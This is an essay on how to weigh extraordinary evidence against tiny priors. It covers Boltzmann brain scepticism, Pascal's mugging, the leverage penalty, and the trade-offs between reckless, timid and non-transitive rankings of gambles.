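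Elga thinks sensory experience is different. Suppose someone learns that a coin toss last night decided whether scientists would put their brain in a vat and feed it the experiences they would have had anyway. It would be absurd for them to look around, see an ordinary bedroom and conclude that their brain was not in a vat. People can step back from what they see and allow for distortion, as drivers do when they look in a side-view mirror. A person who sees an angel can do the same, so they should not assume that they are one of the few whose angels are real.

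### Doubting only the evidence

As Yudkowsky warned in *Pascal's Muggle*, a person who always doubts the evidence and never the prior cannot learn that they are an exception. He was describing people who assume they are among the many with delusions of importance, and who then dismiss even a good argument that they are not as more self-deception.

Yudkowsky adds that this kind of doubt would also rule out things that everyone knows. He supposes, very roughly, that the whole history of the universe contains 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that people on Earth live only 10¹¹ of them. A randomly chosen century of life then has a 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of being one of these. Someone who always explained evidence for such improbable things as delusion would have to conclude that they were not really living on Earth. Yudkowsky thinks looking around the room provides enough evidence to overcome this improbability,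 as long as people who hallucinate such rooms do not greatly outnumber people who are really in them.

He is right about anyone who would dismiss every possible piece of evidence. The best reply is that people can have a particular reason to doubt their evidence more than their prior. A malfunction that began last night could have caused last night's vision, but it could not have affected a probability that the person estimated last year and other people share. Aisha likewise has more reason to doubt a calculation she made at high altitude than a fuel plan she wrote before take-off. If the prior was only a guess, or the person settled on it during the same episode, they should question it too.

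Someone who doubts in this way can still learn that they are exceptional if they can find checks that the suspected fault would not affect.

Sometimes no such check is available, and a person who really is exceptional will go on doubting it. Suppose that one person in a million is exceptional, and that one in 10,000 has the same evidence because of an error. In a population of 100 million, about 100 people would be exceptional and 10,000 would be mistaken. If they all trusted their evidence, a hundred people would be wrong for every one who was right. An exceptional person who doubted their evidence would therefore be reasonable but unlucky, like Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe in frost.

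## What does the possibility of being a Boltzmann brain add?

Fever, delusion and a shortage of oxygen usually leave at least one check unaffected. Modern cosmology raises the possibility of a malfunction that no check could reveal. According to some theories, random fluctuations of matter will eventually form conscious brains with exactly the sensations and memories that a living person has now, and will do so often enough that these brains outnumber ordinary people. The apparent memories of such a *Boltzmann brain* are accidental, so it could seem to remember asking a friend whether the angel was real when neither the friend nor the conversation ever existed.

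### Why some theories predict them

The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, by counting the possible arrangements of its particles. There are far more ways for gas molecules to be spread evenly through a box than crowded into one corner, so a gas left alone almost always spreads out. But given enough time, entropy will sometimes fall by chance, and the probability of a fall shrinks exponentially with its size.

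In the 1890s, Boltzmann suggested that the whole visible world might be the result of a chance fall in entropy in an old and otherwise lifeless universe. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington with pointing out the flaw in 1931. Small falls are so much more common than large ones that an observer who arose this way should expect to see only as much order as an observer needs to exist. A lone brain in empty space would have enough order to think, without a galaxy around it.

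The problem returned in 1998, when astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, the universe may last forever, and long after the stars have died it will settle at a temperature of about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Random fluctuations may continue at any temperature above absolute zero, and they would have unlimited time to produce a brain.

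Carroll illustrates this with two imaginary universes, each as large as the observable part of ours. One lasts about 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of our universe. The other's lifetime in seconds is a number with about 10¹²² digits. Both contain the same number of ordinary observers, which Carroll puts somewhere between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴. The chance that a brain forms in any particular cubic centimetre and second is about one in a number with 10⁶⁶ digits. The short-lived universe will therefore almost certainly never contain a Boltzmann brain, while the number of Boltzmann brains in the long-lived one will have about 10¹²² digits. Changing the definition of a brain, or the number of ordinary observers, would not change whether ordinary observers or Boltzmann brains are more common in either universe.

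Physicists do not know which of these universes ours resembles. Carroll and two colleagues argue that empty space will settle into a quantum state in which nothing ever happens, so no brains will form, but others disagree about what counts as an event in such a state. Empty space might also decay into a different form before any brains appear. Cosmologists still use the problem to test their models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), which describes a universe that repeats itself forever, calculates how short each cycle must be for ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains.

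### From the prediction to "I am probably one"

The sceptical argument has two steps. First, ordinary scientific evidence gives a person good reason to think that most observers who ever have exactly that person's present experience are Boltzmann brains. Second, if that is so, the person is probably a Boltzmann brain.

The second step relies on an indifference principle, which *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (Builes 2024) defends. Under this principle, if two observers in the same world both fit all of a person's evidence about who and when they are, the person should consider themselves equally likely to be either one. Pittard's *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* gives the example of a world with 1,000 observers who have the same experience, 999 of whom are Boltzmann brains. Someone who has that experience and knows that they live in that world should be 99.9 per cent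 sure of being a Boltzmann brain. The principle applies only within a single world, so it does not determine how probable it is that the world contains so many observers with the same experience.

Having arms and legs doesn't prove that an observer is ordinary, because a fluctuation can produce a whole body and the room around it. In a dialogue by Carroll, a scientist proposes a better test. He looks at the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second and looks again. If the radiation were a fluctuation, it would almost certainly have vanished, but it is still there. His colleague replies that in a universe full of fluctuations, most observers who remember passing this test are fluctuations too. This is the most extreme common-cause error possible, because a single accident produces the observer, the test and the memory of the result.

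### Carroll's charge of instability

Carroll thinks we should reject any theory on which Boltzmann brains dominate, because a person who accepts such a theory has to conclude that their knowledge of physics is probably an accident, and so loses their reason for accepting the theory. His argument doesn't depend on evidence that we are not Boltzmann brains. He calls these theories "cognitively unstable", meaning that "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", and recommends giving them a probability of zero, or very close to it, before looking at any data.

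Carroll admits that such a theory might still be true. He dismisses it partly for the practical reason that nobody can do science while distrusting every measurement. That is a good reason to work on other theories, but a doubtful reason to assign this one a probability of zero, which Jaynes rejected even for telepathy. A universe could last long enough to produce Boltzmann brains even if that made it impossible for its inhabitants to do science.

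Elga denies that there is any instability. As with the pill bottle, a person can ask how probable their experience was under each hypothesis without first assuming that their memories are accurate. If the experience of reading about an enormous universe were far more probable for a Boltzmann brain than under any other hypothesis, a person could coherently conclude from that experience that they were a Boltzmann brain, without relying on the truth of the physics books. Elga thinks this supposition is wildly implausible, but it shows that the conclusion need not undermine itself. Carroll is still right that nobody can reach the conclusion in the usual way, by trusting the books.

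### Why an orderly experience counts against it

A better reason to doubt that one is a Boltzmann brain is that one's experience makes sense. Yudkowsky points out in *Forcing Anthropics* (2009) that most possible visual fields look more like television static than like words on a screen. Random motion would therefore produce a huge number of confused brains for every one that seemed to be reading a paragraph.

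Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, turns this into a calculation. Suppose there are N_O possible orderly experiences and N_D disorderly ones, and ordinary people have only the orderly kind. One theory says that there are only ordinary people, so the probability of any particular orderly experience is 1/N_O. A rival theory adds so many Boltzmann brains, with experiences spread evenly over all the possibilities, that the ordinary people hardly count. The probability of the same experience is then only about 1/(N_O + N_D). Dividing one by the other gives

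likelihood ratio ≈ 1 + N_D/N_O

If a theory on which Boltzmann brains dominate predicts a million disorderly experiences for each orderly one, a single orderly experience favours the theory without Boltzmann brains by about a million to one. The true ratio is presumably far larger. Page concludes that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject theories on which Boltzmann brains dominate, even if those theories are simpler and so have a somewhat higher prior.

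Elga uses the same comparison to work out what someone should believe if the indifference principle is true. On one hypothesis, the universe is too small for Boltzmann brains and the person is an ordinary human. On the other, the universe is large and the person is a Boltzmann brain. The person's evidence includes astronomical results that seem to show a large universe, which would be surprising on the first hypothesis. But it would be far more surprising for a Boltzmann brain to have any coherent experience, let alone one of reading about astronomy. So the person should be confident that the universe is small, despite the astronomical results.

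This is an odd way to learn the size of the universe, and it depends on a disputed assumption. Page and Elga treat a person's experience as a random draw from all the experiences in the universe. Carroll describes an objection that the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki raised to this kind of reasoning. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If they do, over 99 per cent of the intelligent beings in the solar system are Jovians, so a randomly chosen one would probably not be human. Without looking at Jupiter, a human who reasons this way can become more than 99 per cent sure that there are no Jovians.

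Carroll prefers a rule on which people treat themselves as randomly chosen only from the observers who have exactly their data. The rule gives people no reason to doubt that Jovians exist, since they already know that they are human. But it also removes Page's argument, because it excludes the confused brains from the comparison. In a large universe, most of the remaining observers are Boltzmann brains with orderly experiences, so Carroll needs the charge of instability to avoid the sceptical conclusion.

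Yudkowsky was torn over the same assumption. He imagined a coin toss deciding whether a billion copies of him would wake in red rooms and one in a green room, or the reverse. If waking in a red room gave him no evidence about the coin, it seemed that having an orderly experience should give him no evidence about Boltzmann brains. He could not accept that conclusion, yet he ended the post by promising to argue the next day that waking in a red room gives him no evidence about the coin.

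### Refusing to be indifferent

The other way to stop the argument is to deny its second step, so that a person can accept that they have countless duplicates and still be confident that they are not one of them. *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2025) takes this approach, and also relies on the rarity of orderly experience. A Boltzmann brain is less likely than an ordinary person to have a coherent experience, so having such an experience does not support the hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain, even if the experience is of a lecture about how many Boltzmann brains there are.

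In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz gives a short argument for the same choice. People know from physics that they live on a planet that orbits a star, which is false of a Boltzmann brain. So nobody can trust all of physics and also conclude from it that they are a Boltzmann brain. People have to give up either their trust in scientific methods or the indifference principle, and Schwarz gives up the principle. He admits that this begs the question against a sceptic, but does not think that one should try to argue on the sceptic's terms.

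*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) goes further and treats this as a problem of priors rather than cosmology. Without a prior preference for orderly explanations, people would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none, because any experience is compatible with endless disorderly worlds. With a suitable prior that favours simple patterns, even observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will conclude that they are ordinary. On this view, the fact that a cosmological model predicts Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject it.

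Externalists about evidence, such as Timothy Williamson, offer a different reason for rejecting the second step. They say that a person's evidence includes facts about the world as well as how things seem. If someone is holding a telephone, their evidence includes the telephone, while the evidence of a brain in empty space does not. The indifference principle covers only observers who fit all of one's evidence, so it would not apply to these two. This may be true, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to find out which of the two they are. Nor does it much help someone who sees an angel and wants to know whether their evidence includes an angel or only the appearance of one.

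Being biased towards the view that one is ordinary cannot always be reasonable. In Elga's example, a coin toss may have put someone's brain in a vat, and looking around the bedroom should not reassure them that it didn't. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) agree in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that bias helps against scepticism, but find that it causes puzzles about when to match one's confidence to known chances and to one's own expected future opinions.

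Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that indifference has an absurd consequence of its own. Suppose a person knows that they are an ordinary observer with perfectly reliable senses. They should be able to accept whatever their evidence supports, including that nearly all brains with the same evidence are Boltzmann brains. But Dogramaci and Schoenfield derive from the indifference principle that such a person could never be even 50 per cent confident of this. Their proof also assumes that if someone is a Boltzmann brain, their evidence is worthless and leaves that conclusion improbable.

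Pittard rejects the premise, because the conclusion concerns only brains with one particular body of evidence. He imagines someone who seems to remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. A reliable person would get this result about once in 10³⁰ attempts, whereas a random memory is about as likely to be of 100 tails as of any other number. Suppose Boltzmann brains make up only 10 per cent of brains with orderly experiences, and that both kinds are equally likely to remember tossing 100 coins. Among those who remember 100 tails, Boltzmann brains would outnumber reliable people by about 10²⁷ to one. So a person can have evidence that almost only Boltzmann brains have, even where Boltzmann brains are rare. This seems a good answer to the proof, and it doesn't require giving up the indifference principle.

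### Pittard's more general worry

Pittard agrees that nobody should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. He thinks the real danger lies elsewhere. Suppose someone seems to remember many reports that cosmologists agree on theories that predict a vast majority of Boltzmann brains. There are three possibilities:

- The prediction is true.
- The prediction is false, but cosmologists really do agree on these theories.
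- The prediction is false and cosmologists do not agree on the theories, so the person's memories of the reports are misleading.

If indifference is correct, a person who accepts the prediction can no longer trust their memory. If the reports are misleading, the person may be dreaming, hallucinating or the victim of a huge conspiracy, so they cannot trust their memory in that case either. They can avoid scepticism only by believing that the scientists are wrong. But as the apparent evidence for the theories gets stronger, it becomes harder to believe that all the scientists are mistaken.

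For example, suppose the prior probability of a deception or delusion that produces such reports is one in a billion. If honest scientists had a 1 in 100 chance of finding today's evidence in a universe without Boltzmann brains, a scientific mistake would be ten million times more probable than a deception or delusion. If the evidence became strong enough to reduce that chance to 10⁻¹⁵, a deception or delusion would be a million times more probable than a mistake.

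In the same way, Mrs Stewart's card guesses persuaded Jaynes of deception, not telepathy. For comparison, Pittard describes someone who collects 100 coins from fountains, sofas and shops, tosses them alone in a wood and sees every one land tails. Dreams and hallucinations are improbable, but far less so than getting that result by chance.

Elga had already noted that if the evidence for a large universe were strong enough to outweigh the rarity of coherent Boltzmann brains, it would also raise the probability that the person was insane, the target of a conspiracy or a brain in a vat. The person should then believe that something was badly wrong without being confident of any particular explanation.

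Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to put much pressure on anyone. Cosmologists disagree about the standard model, and an error in its prediction would not be very surprising. His argument also depends on indifference and on the assumption that a brain's experience depends only on its internal state, so that an exact copy in empty space would have the same experience. Still, the argument shows that strong evidence for a hypothesis nobody can consistently believe may be evidence of an ordinary malfunction.

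### Chance as a limit on all evidence

The possibility of Boltzmann brains also matters to people who don't worry about being one. Random motion can produce any experience, so the false-report probability, e, can never be exactly zero. However many friends, cameras and sealed envelopes confirm a hypothesis, there is some chance that it is false and a fluctuation produced the whole experience.

It does not take a brain in empty space. The man in *Pascal's Muggle* who still refused to pay after the sky opened pointed out that the neurons already in his head might rearrange themselves by chance. For a rough and deliberately harsh estimate, suppose that an experience depends on what each of 100 billion neurons does at each of 1,000 moments, and that each has only a 1 in 10 chance of randomly doing what the experience requires. The probability of getting the whole pattern by chance is then

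(1/10)^(10¹¹ × 10³) = 1 in a number with about 10¹⁴ digits

For most purposes, we can ignore the possibility of being a Boltzmann brain. If the prior probability of a real angel is one in a trillion, ordinary hallucinations and pranks limit the strength of the evidence long before random neurons do. The same goes for a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸, roughly the probability Yudkowsky gives for being one of the few people who can affect 10⁸⁰ others. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he notes that overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, while the eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. Ordinary errors may still weaken the evidence, but better checks can reduce them, and the probability that random neurons produced the evidence is far too low to matter.

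A prior of one in a googolplex is different, because a googolplex has 10¹⁰⁰ digits. Even if a person ruled out every error except neurons firing at random, a false report produced that way would still be more probable than the truth by a factor with about 10¹⁰⁰ digits. Yudkowsky's other example, one in 3^^^3, is smaller still.

Yudkowsky estimates that the evidence a person could receive in a century has a likelihood ratio of at most about 10²⁶ digits, a limit he calls absurdly generous. He assumes a million bits a second and at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit, which by my arithmetic gives only about 4 × 10¹⁶ digits. Either ratio is far too small to overcome odds of a googolplex to one against. He also expects Boltzmann brains and other strange minds to become the better explanation well before the evidence gets that strong. This is plausible, because a false memory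 of a century of evidence can form as quickly as a false memory of a minute.

The number of people in the hypothesis also matters. If the mugger is telling the truth about a googolplex of people, an enormous number of them will hallucinate this very conversation by chance, while only a few can really be in a position to save the rest. With 10⁸⁰ people, the expected number of such hallucinations is practically zero. This is why Yudkowsky thinks that someone can learn that they live on Earth, but not that they alone can save 3^^^3 others. The same reasoning lends some support to the leverage penalty.

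### Deciding as if one were not a Boltzmann brain

People may not need to take Boltzmann brains into account when deciding what to do, whatever they believe about them. In a comment on *Forcing Anthropics*, a reader advised "Optimize for the signal, not for the noise," arguing that such brains cannot benefit from being rational because their decisions have little or no effect.

The argument follows from the definition of expected utility. Let q be the probability that the person is a Boltzmann brain. If they are, every choice leads to the same result, so the difference between acts A and B is

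(1 − q) × (value of A if ordinary − value of B if ordinary)

Changing q changes the size of this difference, but as long as q is below 1, it cannot change which act is better. In the smoke-alarm example, getting up had an expected utility of −1 and staying in bed about −99, an advantage of 98 for getting up. The choice makes no difference if the sleeper is a Boltzmann brain, since there is then no bed to leave and no fire to escape. If the sleeper is 99.9 per cent sure of being one, the advantage therefore falls to 0.098, but getting up is still better.

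Cases in which a person's choice has no effect therefore don't affect what they should do, though they still affect what they should believe. Someone who sees the sky open can't justify refusing to pay the mugger by saying that they are probably a Boltzmann brain, since such a brain has no money to lose. But someone whose neurons have randomly misfired in an ordinary alley does have money to lose, as does anyone who is hallucinating or talking to a con artist. These cases still matter to the decision, and they are far more common.

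People have made the same argument about total insanity. Someone who finds himself at a school for wizards might suspect that he is a hospital patient imagining it all. If he is so disturbed that he cannot tell whether he has legs, or whether he is really saying the words he hears himself say, he cannot choose actions for their effects, so he may as well behave as though the school were real.

This works only if the insanity is total. Real patients live among other people, and their movements usually have some connection with what they intend. A man who believes he is fighting a demon may be hitting a nurse, and if he decides to put down his weapon, the nurse is probably safer. Abraham's case is similar, because even if he imagines the voice, the knife and the boy are real. Treating every suspected delusion as a case where nothing matters would mean ignoring the cases in which a mistake does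 the most harm.

Even for Boltzmann brains, the assumption that choices make no difference is not quite right. A brief experience can be pleasant or unpleasant, and some people think that this matters in itself. Suppose the sleeper can enjoy one more second of warmth by staying in bed, and that this second is worth 0.001 to a Boltzmann brain with the same experience. Getting up is then better only if

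(1 − q) × 98 > q × 0.001

If the odds of being a Boltzmann brain exceed 98,000 to one, the extra second of warmth outweighs the danger of fire. The figures for Carroll's long-lived universe give enormously higher odds.

One reply is that the choice comes too late. Most Boltzmann brains with this experience will fall apart before they can enjoy anything, and most of the survivors will have a chaotic experience next. This lowers the value of choosing the extra second, but a universe that lasts long enough will also produce vast numbers of brains that survive for several orderly seconds. The practical argument is therefore reliable only for someone who already has good reason to keep q fairly low, or who gives no weight to such brief pleasures. Page's argument and the case for rejecting indifference both give reasons to keep q low, so the practical argument cannot replace them.

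Carroll expects a long-lived universe to produce larger fluctuations too, including Boltzmann people, solar systems and even galaxies. In his model, the number of digits in the odds against a fluctuation grows in proportion to its mass. The Sun has about 10³³ times as many protons and neutrons as his minimal brain, so the odds against a randomly formed solar system have about 10⁹⁹ digits. That number of digits is still tiny compared with 10¹²², so the universe would contain far more random solar systems than ordinary ones. Lone brains would outnumber both.

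People in a solar system that formed by chance could live for decades, have children and put out fires, so their choices would have lasting effects and would still count in deciding what to do. But this possibility seldom favours a different choice. Even if their memories of how fire behaves are accidental, they have no better information to act on, and if those memories happen to be right, they should get out of bed like anyone else. The differences would mostly concern things far away or in the past. Someone who remembers borrowing ten dollars from a friend may never have borrowed it, though the friend would still be glad of the money. The distant people a mugger offers to save would probably not exist.

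## Can enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability?

The possibility of error makes an extraordinary claim less believable, but it doesn't limit how large the claimed benefit can be. Suppose again that the prior probability of a real angel is one in a trillion and the false-report probability is one in a million. Someone who sees an angel should then think it has about a one in a million chance of being real. The angel asks for the sacrifice of one life and promises to save a billion lives in return. If every life counts equally, the expected number saved is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 1,000, so making the sacrifice has a much higher expected utility than refusing.

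The person might then learn that such hallucinations are a thousand times more common than they had thought. The probability of a real angel falls to one in a billion, and the sacrifice only breaks even. But if the angel promises to save a trillion lives instead, the expected number saved is 1,000 again. If the vision provided no evidence at all, the probability would return to the prior of one in a trillion, and the sacrifice would still save more than one life in expectation if the angel promised to save more than a trillion. Doubting the evidence therefore doesn't justify refusing every such offer unless the prior also falls as the promise grows.

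### Why promises outgrow priors

Formal versions of Occam's razor lower the prior for elaborate stories. Each extra bit (a 0 or a 1) needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. This may be enough to offset the stakes when a mugger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky suggests that a full description of the mugger's home universe, and of his reasons for making the offer, might take more than 332 bits. The prior would then be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the expected number of lives saved would be less than one.

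But the mugger can offer a googolplex of lives instead. To make the prior small enough to offset that promise, the description would have to be about a googol bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet the mugger has only replaced one short word with another. If the change adds ten bits to the description, the prior becomes about a thousand times smaller, while the promise grows by a factor with almost a googol digits.

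This causes trouble even for someone who never meets a mugger. A person can predict what they will see next by adding up the predictions of every hypothesis, weighted by its probability. The sum converges because no hypothesis can make an experience more than certain, so very improbable hypotheses add very little. But outcomes may have no limit on how good or bad they can be. If utilities grow faster than probabilities shrink, each less probable hypothesis can add more to the sum than the one before, and the expected utility of even an ordinary act never converges to a finite number.

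### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to make the prior probability shrink as the promised number of lives grows. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, hardly any of those people can be in the same position themselves. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an event, and up to ten events deciding each person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100 in N chance of being responsible for N others. The leverage penalty is based on this reasoning. Leaving out the factor of 100, the prior is 1/N, and multiplying it by the N lives at stake always gives one, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

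Yudkowsky argues that people can still have enough evidence to believe that they matter under a penalty like this, and he uses the human race as a test. In his example of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the future of all the galaxies within reach depends on the few people who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of them is 10⁻⁶⁹, or about 10⁻⁶⁸ after allowing for ten decisive events. Overcoming this prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which a person can quickly get by looking around a room.

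Suppose 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves those galaxies. Being one of them is only ten million times less probable than being an Earthling, and overcoming that difference takes another 23 bits of evidence. Nearly all the improbability comes from living on Earth at all, and people already accept that they do.

The penalty has stranger results when the numbers are larger. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist whose colleague finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. If the equations are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, so the physicist could affect a googolplex of lives. Under the penalty, he gives his having that much influence a prior of one in a googolplex and rejects the equations, however well they fit. A defender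 of the penalty can reply that in such a vast universe, more people would hallucinate the discovery than make it. Even so, it is odd to reject a physical theory because of how many people it would allow to exist.

### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky also imagines a victim who applies the leverage penalty and then updates on the evidence. The mugger offers to save N lives for five dollars, where N is 3^^^3. The victim puts the chance that the offer is genuine at 1/N and refuses. The mugger then opens a fiery gap in the sky, a sight the victim judges at least a billion times more probable if the offer is genuine. The probability that it is genuine rises to 10⁹/N. With N lives at stake, the expected benefit is a billion lives, so the victim hands over the money while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying.

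This victim at least responds to evidence, and would respond in the same way to any value of N. But Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "overly clever", and is nervous about someone paying for a benefit they think has practically no chance of happening. He would rather question the prior once the sky had opened.

His unease seems right, because the figure of a billion lives comes from multiplying an unimaginably large number by an unimaginably small one that the victim chose to match it. If the penalty is wrong by a factor of a thousand, so is the answer, and the victim has no way to detect the error.

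The leverage penalty is not enough by itself, even before the sky opens. The mugger can point out that a 1/N chance of saving N lives saves one life in expectation, which is well worth five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore also keeps the complexity penalty. If the story about the mugger's powers takes 100 bits to describe, its prior probability falls by a further factor of about 10³⁰. The burning sky then raises the expected benefit to only about 10⁻²¹ of a life, which is not worth five dollars.

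The possibility of error limits the benefit too. Let s be the prior probability of the story before the leverage penalty, so that the prior with the penalty is s/N. Using the ceiling p/(p + e), where e is the false-report probability,

expected lives saved ≤ N × (s/N) / (s/N + e) < s/e

For the angel, s is 10⁻¹² and e is 10⁻⁶, so the expected number of lives saved is less than one millionth, whatever the angel promises. The person should not sacrifice a life for that. To expect to save even one life, they would need checks good enough to bring e below 10⁻¹².

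Yudkowsky knew of no better prior than one with both penalties, but he called the problem "wide-open" and expected readers to find faults in his answer.

### Fifty thousand offers from the devil

The other answers accept the probability but change how people weigh it, or deny that the promise gives any reason to pay. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that weighing probabilities differently always has a drawback. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and otherwise nothing. She accepts. He keeps making similar offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

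| Offers accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 per cent |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an improvement, but together they exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three faults:

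- *Recklessness*: for any finite benefit and any probability above zero, some larger finite benefit at that probability is better than the first benefit for certain.
- *Timidity*: for any percentage, however small, there is some gamble whose chance of success should not fall by that percentage for the sake of any finite increase in the prize.
- *Non-transitivity*: one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, but the first is not better than the third.

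The proof follows the devil's method. If a ranking is not timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a small enough loss of probability. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble in a long series of such trades is better than the first. The series can continue until the probability is arbitrarily low, so the ranking is reckless.

Maximising expected utility is reckless if there is no limit to utility. One problem with this arises in the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates 2 happy lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, so a reckless person prefers playing to any definite result. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a recent essay by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, describes how this preference can lose them money. Suppose they own a version of the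 game that creates one extra life whatever happens. Once they know the result, they would pay 100 dollars to swap it for a fresh play of the ordinary game. They can foresee this before the coin lands, so they pay 50 dollars to rule out the swap. But they could have kept their version of the game for free by declining every offer. The example needs infinitely many possible results, though, and Kosonen notes that philosophers disagree about what such cases show about finite ones.

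Timidity has drawbacks in finite cases. Kosonen sets out an argument first made by Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose two events cannot both happen, and their probabilities are 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent. One project creates a million happy lives if the first event happens, and another creates 1,000 if the second does. The first project is clearly better.

Now suppose that 1,000 people on a distant planet will also live happily if the first event happens, whichever project goes ahead. Counting everyone, the first project gives a 10 per cent chance of 1,001,000 happy lives, and the second a 10.01 per cent chance of 1,000. On a timid view, there will be some choice like this in which no number of extra lives makes up for the slightly lower probability. Anyone who holds such a view must either deny that the first project was better to begin with or let a planet they cannot affect change their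 mind. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, makes a similar complaint about letting events in ancient Egypt affect present choices. ("Fanaticism" is another name for recklessness.)

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments against moderate views apply only to less plausible moderate views, while others are just as much of a problem for fanatics. This weakens the case for recklessness, but we must still choose among the three faults.

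### A limit on value

One timid answer is that utility has an upper limit. Suppose that no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 times as much as the life the angel asks for. A one in a million chance of the best possible outcome is then worth at most a thousandth of that life, so the person should refuse no matter what the angel promises. But if the limit were a billion times the value of that life, a large enough promise would still justify the sacrifice.

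A limit on value is more believable for one person's happiness than for the number of people saved. After enough happy years, another might add very little. But it is hard to see why curing a child should matter less because billions of other people are already well.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that a limit on utility can distort choices in which nothing is very improbable. Suppose ten billion happy years take someone almost to the limit, and they must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either ten billion happy years or one hour of misery, and the second gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or two hours of misery. With the limit, the extra years hardly count, so the person should choose the first gamble to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery. Kosonen (2022) found a related problem in her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. If the value of a world is the sum of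 the value in people's lives, a limit on utility can favour gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

A limit on value can even encourage people to act on far-fetched theories. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its citizens can choose an act that helps everyone alive, but only if the history books are right, or an act that helps a few people, but only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the books are right, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing, whereas a terrible past would leave the world much further from the limit, so that helping a few people adds far more. The citizens may therefore have to choose the second act, even though they are nearly certain that the conspiracy theory is false.

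### Ignoring small probabilities

People could instead treat very small probabilities as zero, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended. This appeals to anyone who doubts they can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. But a probability isn't zero just because people can't estimate it. When they are unsure which of several figures is right, the average is usually closer to the higher ones, as in Ord and colleagues' calculations.

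A more serious problem with ignoring small risks is that anyone can divide a large risk into small ones. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post by Kaj Sotala, imagines that an unhealthy diet adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. A person who ignores risks that small will ignore every disease, yet if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one is about 63 per cent. A discussion of *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a road. Looking barely changes the risk of one crossing, but many more pedestrians would die each year if everyone stopped.

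Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. A person lists the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below some threshold, except to break ties. The million diseases then count together. But the method only combines risks within one choice, so a person could still ignore the danger each time they crossed a road. The threshold also creates a sudden jump, because a chance just below it of improving 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a chance just above it of improving one.

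Sotala's own proposal combines risks over a lifetime. He argues that expected utility is a good guide because the results of repeated bets tend towards their average, but some bets are too improbable for this to happen. If someone accepted a deal with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success every second for 60 years, they would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none paid off would be about 99.9999999998 per cent. Sotala suggests ignoring a probability if a person should expect the event to happen less than once in all the times they could take such a bet.

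By this standard, nobody should wear a seat belt. If the chance of a serious crash is one in a million per trip, someone who makes two trips a day for 70 years can expect about 0.05 crashes. Sotala admits that a threshold of once per lifetime is probably too high, and he doesn't know how to choose a lower one. Any sharp threshold also leads to strange behaviour. As the same commenter points out, a person who lives 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years, but might devote their whole life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years.

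The argument from averages also works when the bets are all different. Someone who guards against crashes, fires and hundreds of other accidents will probably benefit from some of these precautions, even if each accident would happen less than once in a lifetime. This is a good reason to take ordinary small risks seriously, but it gives little support for paying the mugger, because a person who paid every wizard they met would probably never benefit even once.

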